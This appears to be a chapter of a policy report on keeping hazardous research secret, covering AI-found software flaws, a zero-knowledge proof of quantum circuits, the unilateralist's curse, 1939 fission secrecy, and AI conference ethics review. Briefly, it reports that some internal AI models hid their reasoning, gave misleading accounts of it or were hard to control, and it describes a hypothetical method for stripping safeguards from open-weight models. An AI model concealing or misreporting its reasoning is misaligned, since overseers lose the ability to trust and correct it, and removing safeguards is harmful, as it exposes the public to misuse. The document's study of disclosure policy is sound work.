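In this case, defenders clearly used the delay. Only a few companies had to act, and a software update was enough. According to a summary from the journal that Horvitz reproduces in *The Paraphrase Project*, the updated software can flag proteins of concern even after somebody has altered their sequences. But the patch protects only against orders placed with companies that screen them and have installed it, and nobody knows how much danger it averted. The variants were computer predictions, and it is unclear how the proteins would behave in the real world.

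### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that instead gave the model to 11 large partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

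Anthropic was much more open about what the model could do. It published a 244-page model card, a document on a model's abilities and risks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that this was the company's first model card for a model it was not selling. Readers could not use the model, but they learned how capable it was and could prepare for others like it.

Anthropic also withheld details of the flaws because, it said at launch, over 99% of those it had found were still unpatched. Its policy follows the software industry's usual rule for coordinated disclosure, which is to publish details 90 days after discovery or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch.

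Some defenders used their early access well. Anthropic wrote in its progress report of 22 May that its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser.

Open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, did worse. By May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked it to slow down. The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) keeps gives these totals for 2 November, counting flaws of every severity:

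| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

Some flaws go to maintainers without outside review, so not every flaw passes through every stage. After seven months, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws they knew about. The true share may be higher, since some projects fix flaws without announcing it, but a patch protects only users who install it. The delay protected people only as fast as others could check reports and write patches, and both took much longer than it took the model to find flaws.

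The head start was short. The Decoder reported that within about a month of the launch, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found it on par with Mythos Preview in cyber evaluations. A newer version of Mythos Preview did somewhat better in later tests. It completed one simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, and AISI says it was the first model to complete a second, harder simulation. Neither simulated network had active defences.

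Better models may also make the 90-day rule too slow. If other people take 12 months on average to find the same flaw, it stays secret for the whole 90 days about 78% of the time. If AI tools cut that average to three months, the figure drops to 37%. Rediscovery has already begun, though in the known cases defenders found the flaws first. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them.

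Managed access to Mythos Preview failed at the start. A small group of outsiders began using the model on the day Anthropic announced it, apparently after guessing its web address, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Next Web. Fortune (2026) reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating.

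Outsiders also have trouble checking claims about flaws they cannot see. Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Garrity, whose employer VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, found that Anthropic's published records were inconsistent. He also found that Claude had rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same flaws.

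Anthropic's partial answer is to publish a hash of each finding, a short code computed from the full text. When it later reveals the text, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text has not changed since the hash was published. Until then, outsiders cannot tell from the hash whether the flaw is real or serious.

In October 2026, Anthropic replaced the single group of partners with three tiers of access, for which security professionals can apply.

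### Proving a result without revealing the method

Researchers can show that a hidden result is real by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that lets one person convince others that a statement is true without telling them why. Google tried this in March 2026 on a finding about code-breaking.

Bitcoin and much of the internet rely on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large enough quantum computer could break, though no such machine exists yet. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that an attack would need fewer than half a million physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates. They published the estimate so that people would start replacing the vulnerable cryptography, but withheld the circuits, the sequences of operations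 that carry out the attack. They reasoned that security researchers often postpone publication when a flaw is hard to fix, and this one was very hard to fix. According to *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026), Google also consulted the US government and urged other teams to follow its example.

The proof worked in four steps:

1. Google wrote a public program that takes a circuit as input, runs it and counts its operations and qubits.
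2. The program tested the secret circuit on about 9,000 inputs. It derived them from the circuit itself, so Google could not pick easy ones.
3. Cryptographic software produced a proof that the program had run correctly and that the circuit had passed within the stated limits.
4. Anyone could check the proof, along with a hash that tied it to one particular circuit.

Babbush and colleagues acknowledged that this leaked two facts about their general approach, but earlier work had used both.

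Within about two weeks, the security company Trail of Bits had forged a better result. Its *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that bugs could make Google's program undercount a circuit's operations. The company's fake circuit passed every check while appearing to use none of the most resource-intensive operation. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected. But people who rely on such a proof have to trust the code behind it instead of the judgement of experts who have read the method.

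The secret lasted two months, until Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, published circuits that needed about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but 6.5% to 10% fewer computationally demanding operations. He also released his code. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) later described an open project in which people and AI agents jointly improved the same kind of circuit.

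Craig Gidney, one of the Google authors, had not expected the secret to last the year. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) writes that he found the improvement about a year before Schrottenloher matched it. Google had already published the key trick in a paper on a different algorithm, he writes, so anyone who read both papers could combine them.

He also gives three general reasons why such proofs will fail to keep secrets. The announcement attracts attention, and because quantum computing is a small field, this could multiply the number of people working on a problem a hundredfold. Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find. Finally, criminals or spies can learn from the proof whom to threaten for the answer.

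The first two reasons contradict the assumption of a constant rate. If rediscovery had taken 12 months on average, the chance of a match within two months would have been 15%. A single case is not enough to separate the announcement's effect on the speed from that of the earlier paper. But a researcher who plans to announce a result and withhold the method should assume a much shorter $T$ than for a result nobody has heard of.

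Gidney now thinks Google should publish openly. Trail of Bits reached a similar view from experience with software flaws, where defenders eventually need technical details that a proof cannot supply. Proofs of this kind also work only for claims that a program can check with a reasonable amount of computation. A circuit is easy to test, but checking a better way to train AI models could require training one.

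The estimate gave defenders a reason to hurry, and the proof made the estimate credible, but keeping the circuits secret helped defenders very little. Google plans to finish replacing its vulnerable cryptography in 2029. The circuits would have had an even chance of staying secret until January of that year only if the mean time to rediscovery had been about four years.

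## Keeping a finding secret when others may find it

Google's circuits stopped being secret when an outsider worked them out independently. If several groups already have the same finding, it can become public sooner. Any of them can publish without the others' consent, so the outcome depends on whichever group is least worried.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten laboratories have made the same discovery, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each assesses the danger independently and has a 10% chance of getting it wrong and publishing. The chance that all ten stay silent is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one publishes. With $N$ groups and an error rate of $p$, the chance is

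$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^N$$

| Groups holding the finding | Chance of publication if each errs 10% of the time | If each errs 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 19% | 2% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% |

Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) named the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* and modelled how the errors arise. In their model, publication has a true value, which is negative if it would do net harm. Each group estimates that value with a random error and publishes if the estimate is positive. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a 10% chance of wrongly publishing corresponds to a true value of about −1.28. The harm from publishing the ten laboratories' finding is therefore larger than the typical error, but at least one of them will still probably publish it.

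No group in the model is selfish, and each underestimates the value as often as it overestimates it. But the group with the highest estimate determines the outcome, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. Auction winners tend to overpay for the same reason.

The 65% figure depends on the laboratories making their mistakes independently. Researchers who trained together and read the same threat assessments will often make the same mistakes. If their judgements always matched, the figure would fall back to 10%. On the other hand, the model leaves out the credit for publishing first.

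People behave roughly as the model predicts. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including AI researchers, doctors and elected policymakers. Participants often went ahead when acting looked only slightly better than not acting, even though others might know more. Fear of sole blame for a bad outcome made them more cautious, but they still acted too often overall. That fear had more effect when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. These conditions may describe the leading AI laboratories better than a large academic field.

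### Consulting others and deferring to the group

The groups could reduce the problem by sharing their data and reasoning before anyone acts, but they may not know of each other's existence, and Bostrom and colleagues note that people can disagree even after hearing all the same facts. Consultation is also awkward when the finding itself is hazardous, because asking another laboratory whether to disclose it reveals part of it.

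A group that cannot consult anyone can require a higher estimated value before it publishes. Its decision to publish only matters if every other group would stay silent, so it should judge what the finding is worth on the assumption that it is the most optimistic group. In one version of the model, each of two groups should publish only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate is above 1. If the ten laboratories in the example used a threshold of 1, each one's error rate would fall from 10% to about 1%, and the chance that any of them published would fall from 65% to about 11%. However, they would also withhold some findings worth publishing, and few researchers could estimate the value of a paper as a number.

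*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that a fully rational researcher would hold back from publishing even without communicating with other researchers. If nobody else would publish, the others must all think it a bad idea, and the researcher has no reason to trust their own judgement over everyone else's. This works only if the others have also made the discovery. Otherwise their silence is no evidence that the finding is dangerous, and a researcher often cannot tell whether others have made it.

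Groups can also agree to let somebody else decide while keeping their own opinions, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would help because it reduces the risk to that of one fallible judge, or 10% in the example. A majority vote would reduce it much further, to about 1 in 7,000, the chance that six or more of the ten laboratories independently make the same mistake.

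Requiring unanimous consent would prevent almost every wrongful publication, but it would also block many useful findings. If each laboratory wrongly objects to 10% of useful findings, the group will block 65% of them.

A vote does not bind a group that nobody knew about, or one that prefers to break the agreement. It is also unclear whether more deference would have been good for science. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and his co-authors conceded, in the published version of *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), that the historical record does not clearly support their principle. That is a good reason to apply the principle only to findings that could do severe and irreversible harm.

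### The physicists' attempt, 1939 to 1940

Nuclear physicists faced this problem in 1939. In January, the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published evidence that neutrons could split uranium atoms, a process soon named fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that a chain reaction could follow if each split released enough new neutrons. He had thought of chain reactions in 1933 and had assigned a British patent on the idea to the Admiralty to keep it secret.

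On 2 February 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose laboratory in Paris was likely to look for the same neutrons. He warned that the neutrons might make a bomb possible, which would be especially dangerous in the hands of certain governments. He also raised the possibility of holding back publication. Joliot-Curie did not reply. In March his team found the neutrons and sent a paper to *Nature*, which printed it on the 18th.

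Two teams at Columbia University, one led by Szilard and the other by Enrico Fermi, had the same result. They had sent papers to the *Physical Review* but asked the journal to delay publication. Fermi disliked secrecy, but by Szilard's later account he agreed to go along with the majority. Once the French paper was out, he saw no point in continuing to hold back.

Szilard's allies tried once more on 31 March, when the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that authors keep submitting papers, so that journals could record who was first, but that journals delay printing them. The French team answered that the idea was reasonable but came too late, because American reporters had already heard about related work in Washington. Joliot-Curie decided to publish.

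The Columbia papers appeared in April. On 22 April, the French team published an estimate that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons. The true figure is nearer 2.5, but either number was high enough to make a chain reaction look possible. Within days, physicists in Göttingen and Hamburg wrote to the German authorities about uranium, and the Hamburg letter mentioned explosives.

Szilard knew exactly whom to ask, and most of them agreed, including colleagues in Britain. The plan failed because one team refused.

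A second attempt at secrecy went better. In the spring of 1940, Fermi's team measured how many neutrons graphite absorbs and found it suitable for a reactor. At Szilard's urging, they kept the result secret. Early in 1941, the German physicist Walther Bothe tested less pure graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was very scarce. This episode may be the best evidence that withholding a single result slowed an opponent. Historians dispute how much difference it made, partly because other German physicists suspected that impurities had caused Bothe's result.

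Other dangerous results were still coming out. In June 1940, the *Physical Review* printed the discovery of element 93, a step towards plutonium, and British physicists protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was by then organising a committee under the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. Journal editors sent the committee papers on fission, and its reviewers advised whether to hold them back. Authors kept their original submission dates, so they did not lose credit by waiting. Reports on plutonium that American scientists submitted early in 1941 appeared in 1946.

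The committee had no legal power over authors; nuclear secrecy became law only after the war. The committee succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because it protected authors' claims to priority and worked through the journals. It also helped that the war had given American physicists a reason to cooperate and that the German invasion of France had broken up the Paris team.

Even so, the silence could reveal the secret. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, he searched the journals in a university library for foreign responses to his work. He found none, and he noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin, urging him to build one too.

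Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research, so Flerov's letter was at most one reason the government restarted its uranium work later that year. But he had correctly inferred from the journals alone that a secret programme existed. A few withheld papers would have been harder to notice if the rest of the field had kept publishing.

### MIRI and DeepMind

Some AI organisations have tried secrecy as a general policy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, studies how to keep very capable AI systems from causing a catastrophe. In November 2018 it announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". It would keep most new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. Its director, Nate Soares, said that a deeper understanding of AI might also help people build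 dangerous systems. He also wanted researchers to follow their ideas without worrying at each step whether the result would be safe to share.

Two years later, Soares reported that the research the policy was meant to protect had largely failed. MIRI stopped making that research its main focus, and in 2024 it announced that it would put public communication and policy work first. Most of the withheld research remains unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether the policy kept dangerous insights secret or only ideas that did not work, or whether critics would have found the flaws sooner if they had seen the work.

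Google DeepMind adopted a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers in 2025 for commercial reasons, according to the Financial Times. One employee told the newspaper that DeepMind had also blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT, fearing it would look like retaliation. A person close to DeepMind replied that it does not block papers on security flaws and routinely publishes them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws. Outsiders could not check either account.

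### Telling safety from profit

A company can withhold findings for both commercial and safety reasons. In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the material was commercially sensitive and could also serve as a roadmap for rivals, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

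Both reasons are plausible, and either would lead the company to make the same redactions. Outsiders cannot know the company's motives, so they have to look at how it makes the decision.

- **Stated criteria.** A company that withholds for safety can say in advance what kind of harm justifies withholding. Its rule should let through harmless results that embarrass the company, and should stop dangerous ones even if publication would bring prestige.
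- **Outside reviewers.** Somebody with no stake in the company's profits should see the withheld material and be free to say whether they agree.
- **An expiry date.** A flaw becomes safer to discuss once people have fixed it. If the silence continues anyway, the company should have to give a new reason.
- **Disclosure to a public body.** A company that fears rivals can still inform a government office in confidence, particularly one that can punish false statements.

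| Case | Stated criterion | Outside reviewer | End date | Public body informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breit's committee, 1940 | Military importance of fission | Scientists on the committee | None fixed | Yes |
| MIRI, 2018 | Release only for a specific benefit | None announced | None | None announced |
| DeepMind, 2025 | "Strategic" work on generative AI | None reported | Six months | None reported |
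| Anthropic's redactions, 2026 | Could speed up other developers | METR saw the evidence | None announced | None reported |

METR's access made the redactions easier to assess. It had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it said the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

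Withholding a model differs from withholding a method because the company gives up sales of access to it, which makes a safety motive more credible. In November 2026, Mills reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic considered some unreleased models unsafe and feared that executives would release too much for profit. Some wanted the companies to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted them to stop training new ones. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

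A company can also profit from keeping a model internal, since using its best model for its own research may put it further ahead of its rivals. But Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Mills' sources said that some internal models were difficult or impossible to control in tests, and that some hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it.

Delays in training are even harder to verify. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original date and that Anthropic alone would decide when the work was good enough. But it accepted that something had been postponed, because Anthropic had already described a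 delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

### Dangers that outsiders cannot see

Secrecy about a dangerous capability can keep a warning from people who could act on it. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* argued in 2025 that when a company learns its model can explain new routes to biological weapons, biosecurity experts and officials need to know immediately. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said after Mills' report that Americans deserved to hear directly from the worried employees.

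METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat reports that METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.

In November 2026, by contrast, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed measurements of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that laboratories usually guard such figures as trade secrets. Pachocki acknowledged that they would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more important.

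The measure, log-perplexity, comes from the probability that a model gives to each token (a word or part of one) that actually comes next in a text it has not seen. For a text of $n$ tokens, it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on a sample of OpenAI's own code, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics scored about 0.76. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the recent model.

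Pachocki expected further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but did not know what they would be. He proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until researchers had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

Outsiders could see from the figures straight away that pretraining progress had accelerated. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that log-perplexity had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI attributed most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation.

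OpenAI revealed very little about its methods, because its numbers show how well each model predicts code but not how to build one that predicts as well. Other companies soon followed. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that Microsoft published a score of 0.819 for its own model on the same test. The post also quotes Nathan Calvin's argument that OpenAI's decision to publish shows such numbers cannot be very commercially sensitive. On 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presented Anthropic's equivalent curve, a month after the company had redacted much of METR's report.

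The numbers can do some harm, because a sudden improvement shows rivals that there is something worth looking for, as Google's announcement about its circuits did, though not where to look. The numbers also leave out a lot. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. By Mowshowitz's reading of the graph, OpenAI's pretraining scores barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, even though the later model was far more capable.

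If a limit were based on these figures, someone would also have to check them. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a deliberately silly example in which a company trains a very capable model never to use the letter Z. The first Z in the test text would make the model's perplexity infinite, so it would look far too weak for the limit to apply. To catch subtler tricks, they want technical auditors to read the training algorithms and data. Companies could then publish only the numbers and show their methods to the auditors.

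Larsen and colleagues also warn that under a limit on training, researchers would keep finding better training methods that companies could not use. Anyone who stole or leaked those methods could speed up other developers, so companies would have more secrets to guard.

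## How ethics review works at conferences and journals

A researcher who decides to publish usually sends the paper to a conference or journal, where people outside the laboratory review it for the first time. Most of these reviewers check whether the science is sound. Some venues add a separate ethics review, in which reviewers look for possible harm or misconduct. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) has one of the oldest ethics review procedures in AI, and other venues have copied parts of it.

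### From impact statements to a checklist

In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical questions and possible consequences for society. Authors could write that this did not apply to their work. The conference also began sending papers to a separate group of ethics reviewers when technical reviewers raised ethical concerns.

The compulsory statement lasted one year. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (NeurIPS, 2021) describes the list of questions that replaced it, which dozens of researchers and ethics specialists helped to write. Some of the wording came from existing checklists on reproducibility (whether other people can repeat a result). With the checklist, researchers were less likely to overlook the question of harm, but they could also more easily answer it in a line or two.

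In the same 2021 post, NeurIPS wrote that a small committee was drawing up criteria for ethics review, which the conference would publish before the paper deadline. In April 2023 the conference added a Code of Ethics. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) called the code a "minimal standard" and explained that researchers could no longer assume their work did more good than harm.

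### What the authors declare

The NeurIPS (2026) paper template ends with a checklist of 16 questions. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "N/A" and justify each answer in a sentence or two. A "no" with a good reason is usually acceptable. If the checklist is missing, the conference rejects the paper without reviewing it. Technical and ethics reviewers see the answers, and the conference publishes them with the final paper.

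One question is whether the research follows the Code of Ethics, and another is whether the paper discusses possible harm to society. Authors have to mention a harmful use only if their work leads directly to it. Somebody who improves an image generator should point out that it could produce deepfakes, but somebody who finds a faster way to train neural networks in general doesn't have to mention that use. This rule spares theorists from speculating, and it also exempts findings that Bostrom would call development hazards, such as a cheaper way to train every kind of model.

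A third question covers safeguards for releasing "data or models that have a high risk for misuse". NeurIPS suggests usage rules, restricted access or safety filters, and asks authors to make an honest effort. The question does not mention methods, so authors who have found a dangerous technique but have no model or dataset to release could reasonably answer "N/A". This is probably the checklist's largest gap for hazardous AI insights.

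Other questions encourage openness. The conference expects a paper with experiments to give readers some way to reproduce them, and a paper about a new algorithm to explain how to reproduce it. But authors do not have to release code, and reviewers cannot reject a paper just for lacking it unless the code is central to the contribution. An author can therefore withhold a working program much more easily than the method behind it.

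### Which harms the rules name

The *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) reprints the Code of Ethics. The code covers harm during the research, such as underpaying participants or collecting personal data without consent, and harm that could follow from the results. It lists the possible harms from results under safety, security, discrimination, surveillance, deception and harassment, the environment, human rights, and bias.

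For most of these, authors only have to think about the harm and tell readers about it. The code is stricter in a few places. The conference does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it prohibits circulating work that builds on or facilitates illegal activity. If a model carries a high risk of misuse, its authors should release it with safeguards that control its use, such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct first. Authors who expose a security flaw should follow the system owner's disclosure procedure.

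On dual use, the code refers readers to the 2022 drug-discovery paper, whose authors withheld the details of their method. But the code gives no guidance on how much of a dangerous method to leave out, and it also requires authors to supply enough information for others to reproduce their results. When these aims conflict, reviewers have to work out a compromise themselves.

### From the flag to the decision

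Technical reviewers read the paper first. NeurIPS (2026) scheduled their reviews for 29 May to 25 June in its evaluations and datasets track, which shares the main track's timeline. A reviewer can send the paper to ethics review by ticking a box for ethical concerns on the review form. An area chair, the senior researcher who oversees reviews of a group of papers, can also send it. If nobody raises a concern, ethics reviewers normally don't see the paper.

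NeurIPS (2026) invited people to nominate themselves as ethics reviewers and asked each to review up to five papers. The main ethics review ran from 6 to 20 July, with an emergency period from 22 July to 13 August for late requests. Some technical reviews were also late. Emergency technical reviewers had until 13 July, so any ethics concern they raised that day left one week of the main ethics review.

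Ethics reviewers mostly examine the concern that somebody has already raised. NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024) asked them to decide four things:

- whether the concern is valid;
- whether the technical reviewers missed any others;
- whether the authors have done enough to reduce the risk, which they need not eliminate;
- what else the authors could do.

Ethics reviewers may conclude that a paper raises no problem, and the conference expected this to happen with some papers. The reviewers and authors generally do not know each other's identities. This protects both sides from favouritism and retaliation, but it makes some claims hard to check. If the authors write that they have warned a company about a flaw, the ethics reviewers may have to take their word for it, because a copy of the correspondence could identify the authors.

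The ethics report goes to the technical reviewers, the area chair and the authors. The authors can answer it, as they can any other review, but cannot submit a revised paper at this stage. NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) gave authors from 24 to 30 July to respond and then a week to discuss the paper with reviewers. If they agree to cut something, they do so in the final version after acceptance. The conference expects them to update the paper in response to the reviews, but the handbook describes no separate check on promises made to an ethics reviewer.

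Area chairs and senior area chairs, not ethics reviewers, decide whether to reject a paper. The program chairs, who run the whole review, settle difficult cases. In extreme cases they may reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality. NeurIPS says such rejections are rare and that, in past cases, it gave authors substantial guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

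Technical reviewers can also act on an ethics report by lowering their score. On the review form, the two highest scores are only for papers with no unaddressed ethical considerations, and such considerations are listed as a possible reason for the lowest score. A paper rejected because of a lowered score looks like any other rejected paper, so a count of explicit ethical rejections would understate how much the reports affect decisions.

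The conference publishes the ordinary reviews of every accepted paper, but it publishes the ethics review only if the authors choose. It does not publicly label the papers that reviewers have flagged, which avoids drawing attention to a dangerous result. These practices also keep readers from learning what the authors removed, or why.

### Other AI conferences

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) adapted its research-ethics rules from the NeurIPS code. In *Research Ethics*, ICML asks authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their work, to explain their decisions and, where feasible, to propose ways to reduce the risks. ICML's 2025 rules, set out in *Publication Ethics* and since replaced, did not require authors to fully cover speculative misuse of general-purpose methods.

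A reviewer who flags a paper for ICML (2026) must explain the concern and choose the expertise the ethics reviewer should have, such as fairness, harmful applications, privacy and security, or legal compliance. A technique for attacking computers might fit under harmful applications or under privacy and security, although the form's only example for the latter is personally identifiable information. ICML also had less time for ethics review than NeurIPS. It left 12 days between the deadline for technical reviews and the start of discussion with authors, and announced decisions about three weeks after that discussion ended.

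The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) requires authors to follow its code of ethics and lets them add an ethics statement outside the page limit. Its review forms have offered a category for "potentially harmful insights, methodologies and applications", which fits a hazardous AI finding better than anything on ICML's list. But ICLR posts submissions online during review, so people may have already downloaded a dangerous paper by the time an ethics reviewer receives it.

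Conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) share a reviewing service called ACL Rolling Review. The service acknowledges that its author checklist is largely based on the 2021 NeurIPS one. Unlike NeurIPS, it filters reviewers' concerns before anyone writes a full ethics report. Under its *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, reviewers must justify flagging a paper, and ethics chairs make an initial assessment before they assign ethics reviewers. The guidelines warn that too many flags burden the process and might delay valuable research.

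ACL's *Ethics Chair Handbook* asked the chairs of the 2025 conference to aim to complete this first check within 48 hours. They were to assign two ethics reviewers to each paper where possible, and to finish before area chairs made their final decisions in early May. ACL's *ethical review recommendations* advise conferences to allow at least two to three weeks for ethics review and to refuse late flags. The main NeurIPS period is 15 days, one day longer than that minimum, but NeurIPS also has an emergency period for late cases.

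ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* define a substantial ethical issue as an increased risk of harm outside the current norms of language research. Reviewers can easily apply this test to a study that exposes people's private messages, because most researchers agree that such exposure is wrong. The test works badly for dangers that the field has grown used to. If researchers routinely publish working attacks on chatbots, another one falls within the norms, however much it would help a criminal. The guidelines do acknowledge that norms change.

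### Security conferences and journals

Computer security researchers have had longer to develop habits of disclosure. USENIX Security, a leading conference in the field, requires authors to discuss the ethics of their work in the paper. Those who have found vulnerabilities must explain what they have done or plan to do about them, such as telling the vendor. The organisers can reject a paper that raises serious ethical or legal concerns, and a research ethics committee helps them with difficult cases. The conference also expects authors to share their code and data or to explain why they cannot.

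These rules call for authors to state whom they told about the flaw and what those people can do about it, details that AI checklists often leave vague. This information is useful when a vendor can issue a patch, but much less useful when people have already downloaded the model.

Nature Portfolio, the publisher of *Nature* and *Nature Machine Intelligence*, leaves the decision to each journal's editor. Editors can seek outside advice on anything in a paper that worries them, including security threats, and usually do so during technical review. Under a separate policy on biological weapons, the publisher reserves the right to consult experts on the risk of publishing a paper, but expects the risk to outweigh the benefits very rarely, if ever. Authors in the life sciences fill in a form with questions about dual-use research of concern and a list of types of dangerous experiment, such as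 making a vaccine ineffective.

A journal can spend longer on a paper than a conference can because it has no fixed date by which every decision must be ready. *Nature Machine Intelligence* could spend five months on the drug-discovery paper, which would be hard for a conference that receives thousands of papers for a single week in December.

| Venue | Who raises a concern | Who examines it | What the venue can do | When |
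|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Technical reviewers, area chairs | Ethics reviewers | Recommend changes; program chairs can reject in extreme cases | Mainly 6–20 July in 2026, before authors respond |
| ICML | Technical reviewers | Ethics reviewers with the chosen expertise | Expect authors to discuss risks; reviewers can lower scores | Between submission in January and decisions on 30 April in 2026 |
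| ICLR | Technical reviewers | Ethics reviewers | Hold authors to its code of ethics | After the paper is already online |
| ACL Rolling Review | Technical reviewers and editors, with reasons | Ethics chairs, then ethics reviewers | Recommend changes before the final decision | Two to three weeks, under ACL's advice |
| USENIX Security | Technical reviewers | Research ethics committee | Demand an account of disclosure; reject | From submission onwards |
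| Nature Portfolio | Editors | Outside advisers | Ask for cuts or refuse the paper | Usually alongside technical review |

### An invented submission

Suppose a university team submits a paper to NeurIPS on a method for removing the safeguards from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The method takes an afternoon on one ordinary graphics card. The altered models answer requests they used to refuse and are otherwise as capable as before. The team plans to publish its code but not the altered models.

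On the checklist, the authors have to admit a direct path to harm, since removing safeguards is what the method is for. On the question about releasing risky data or models they write "N/A", because they are releasing neither. A technical reviewer thinks that answer is too convenient and flags the paper. Two ethics reviewers then send the authors these questions:

- How much easier is this than using the tools that are already online?
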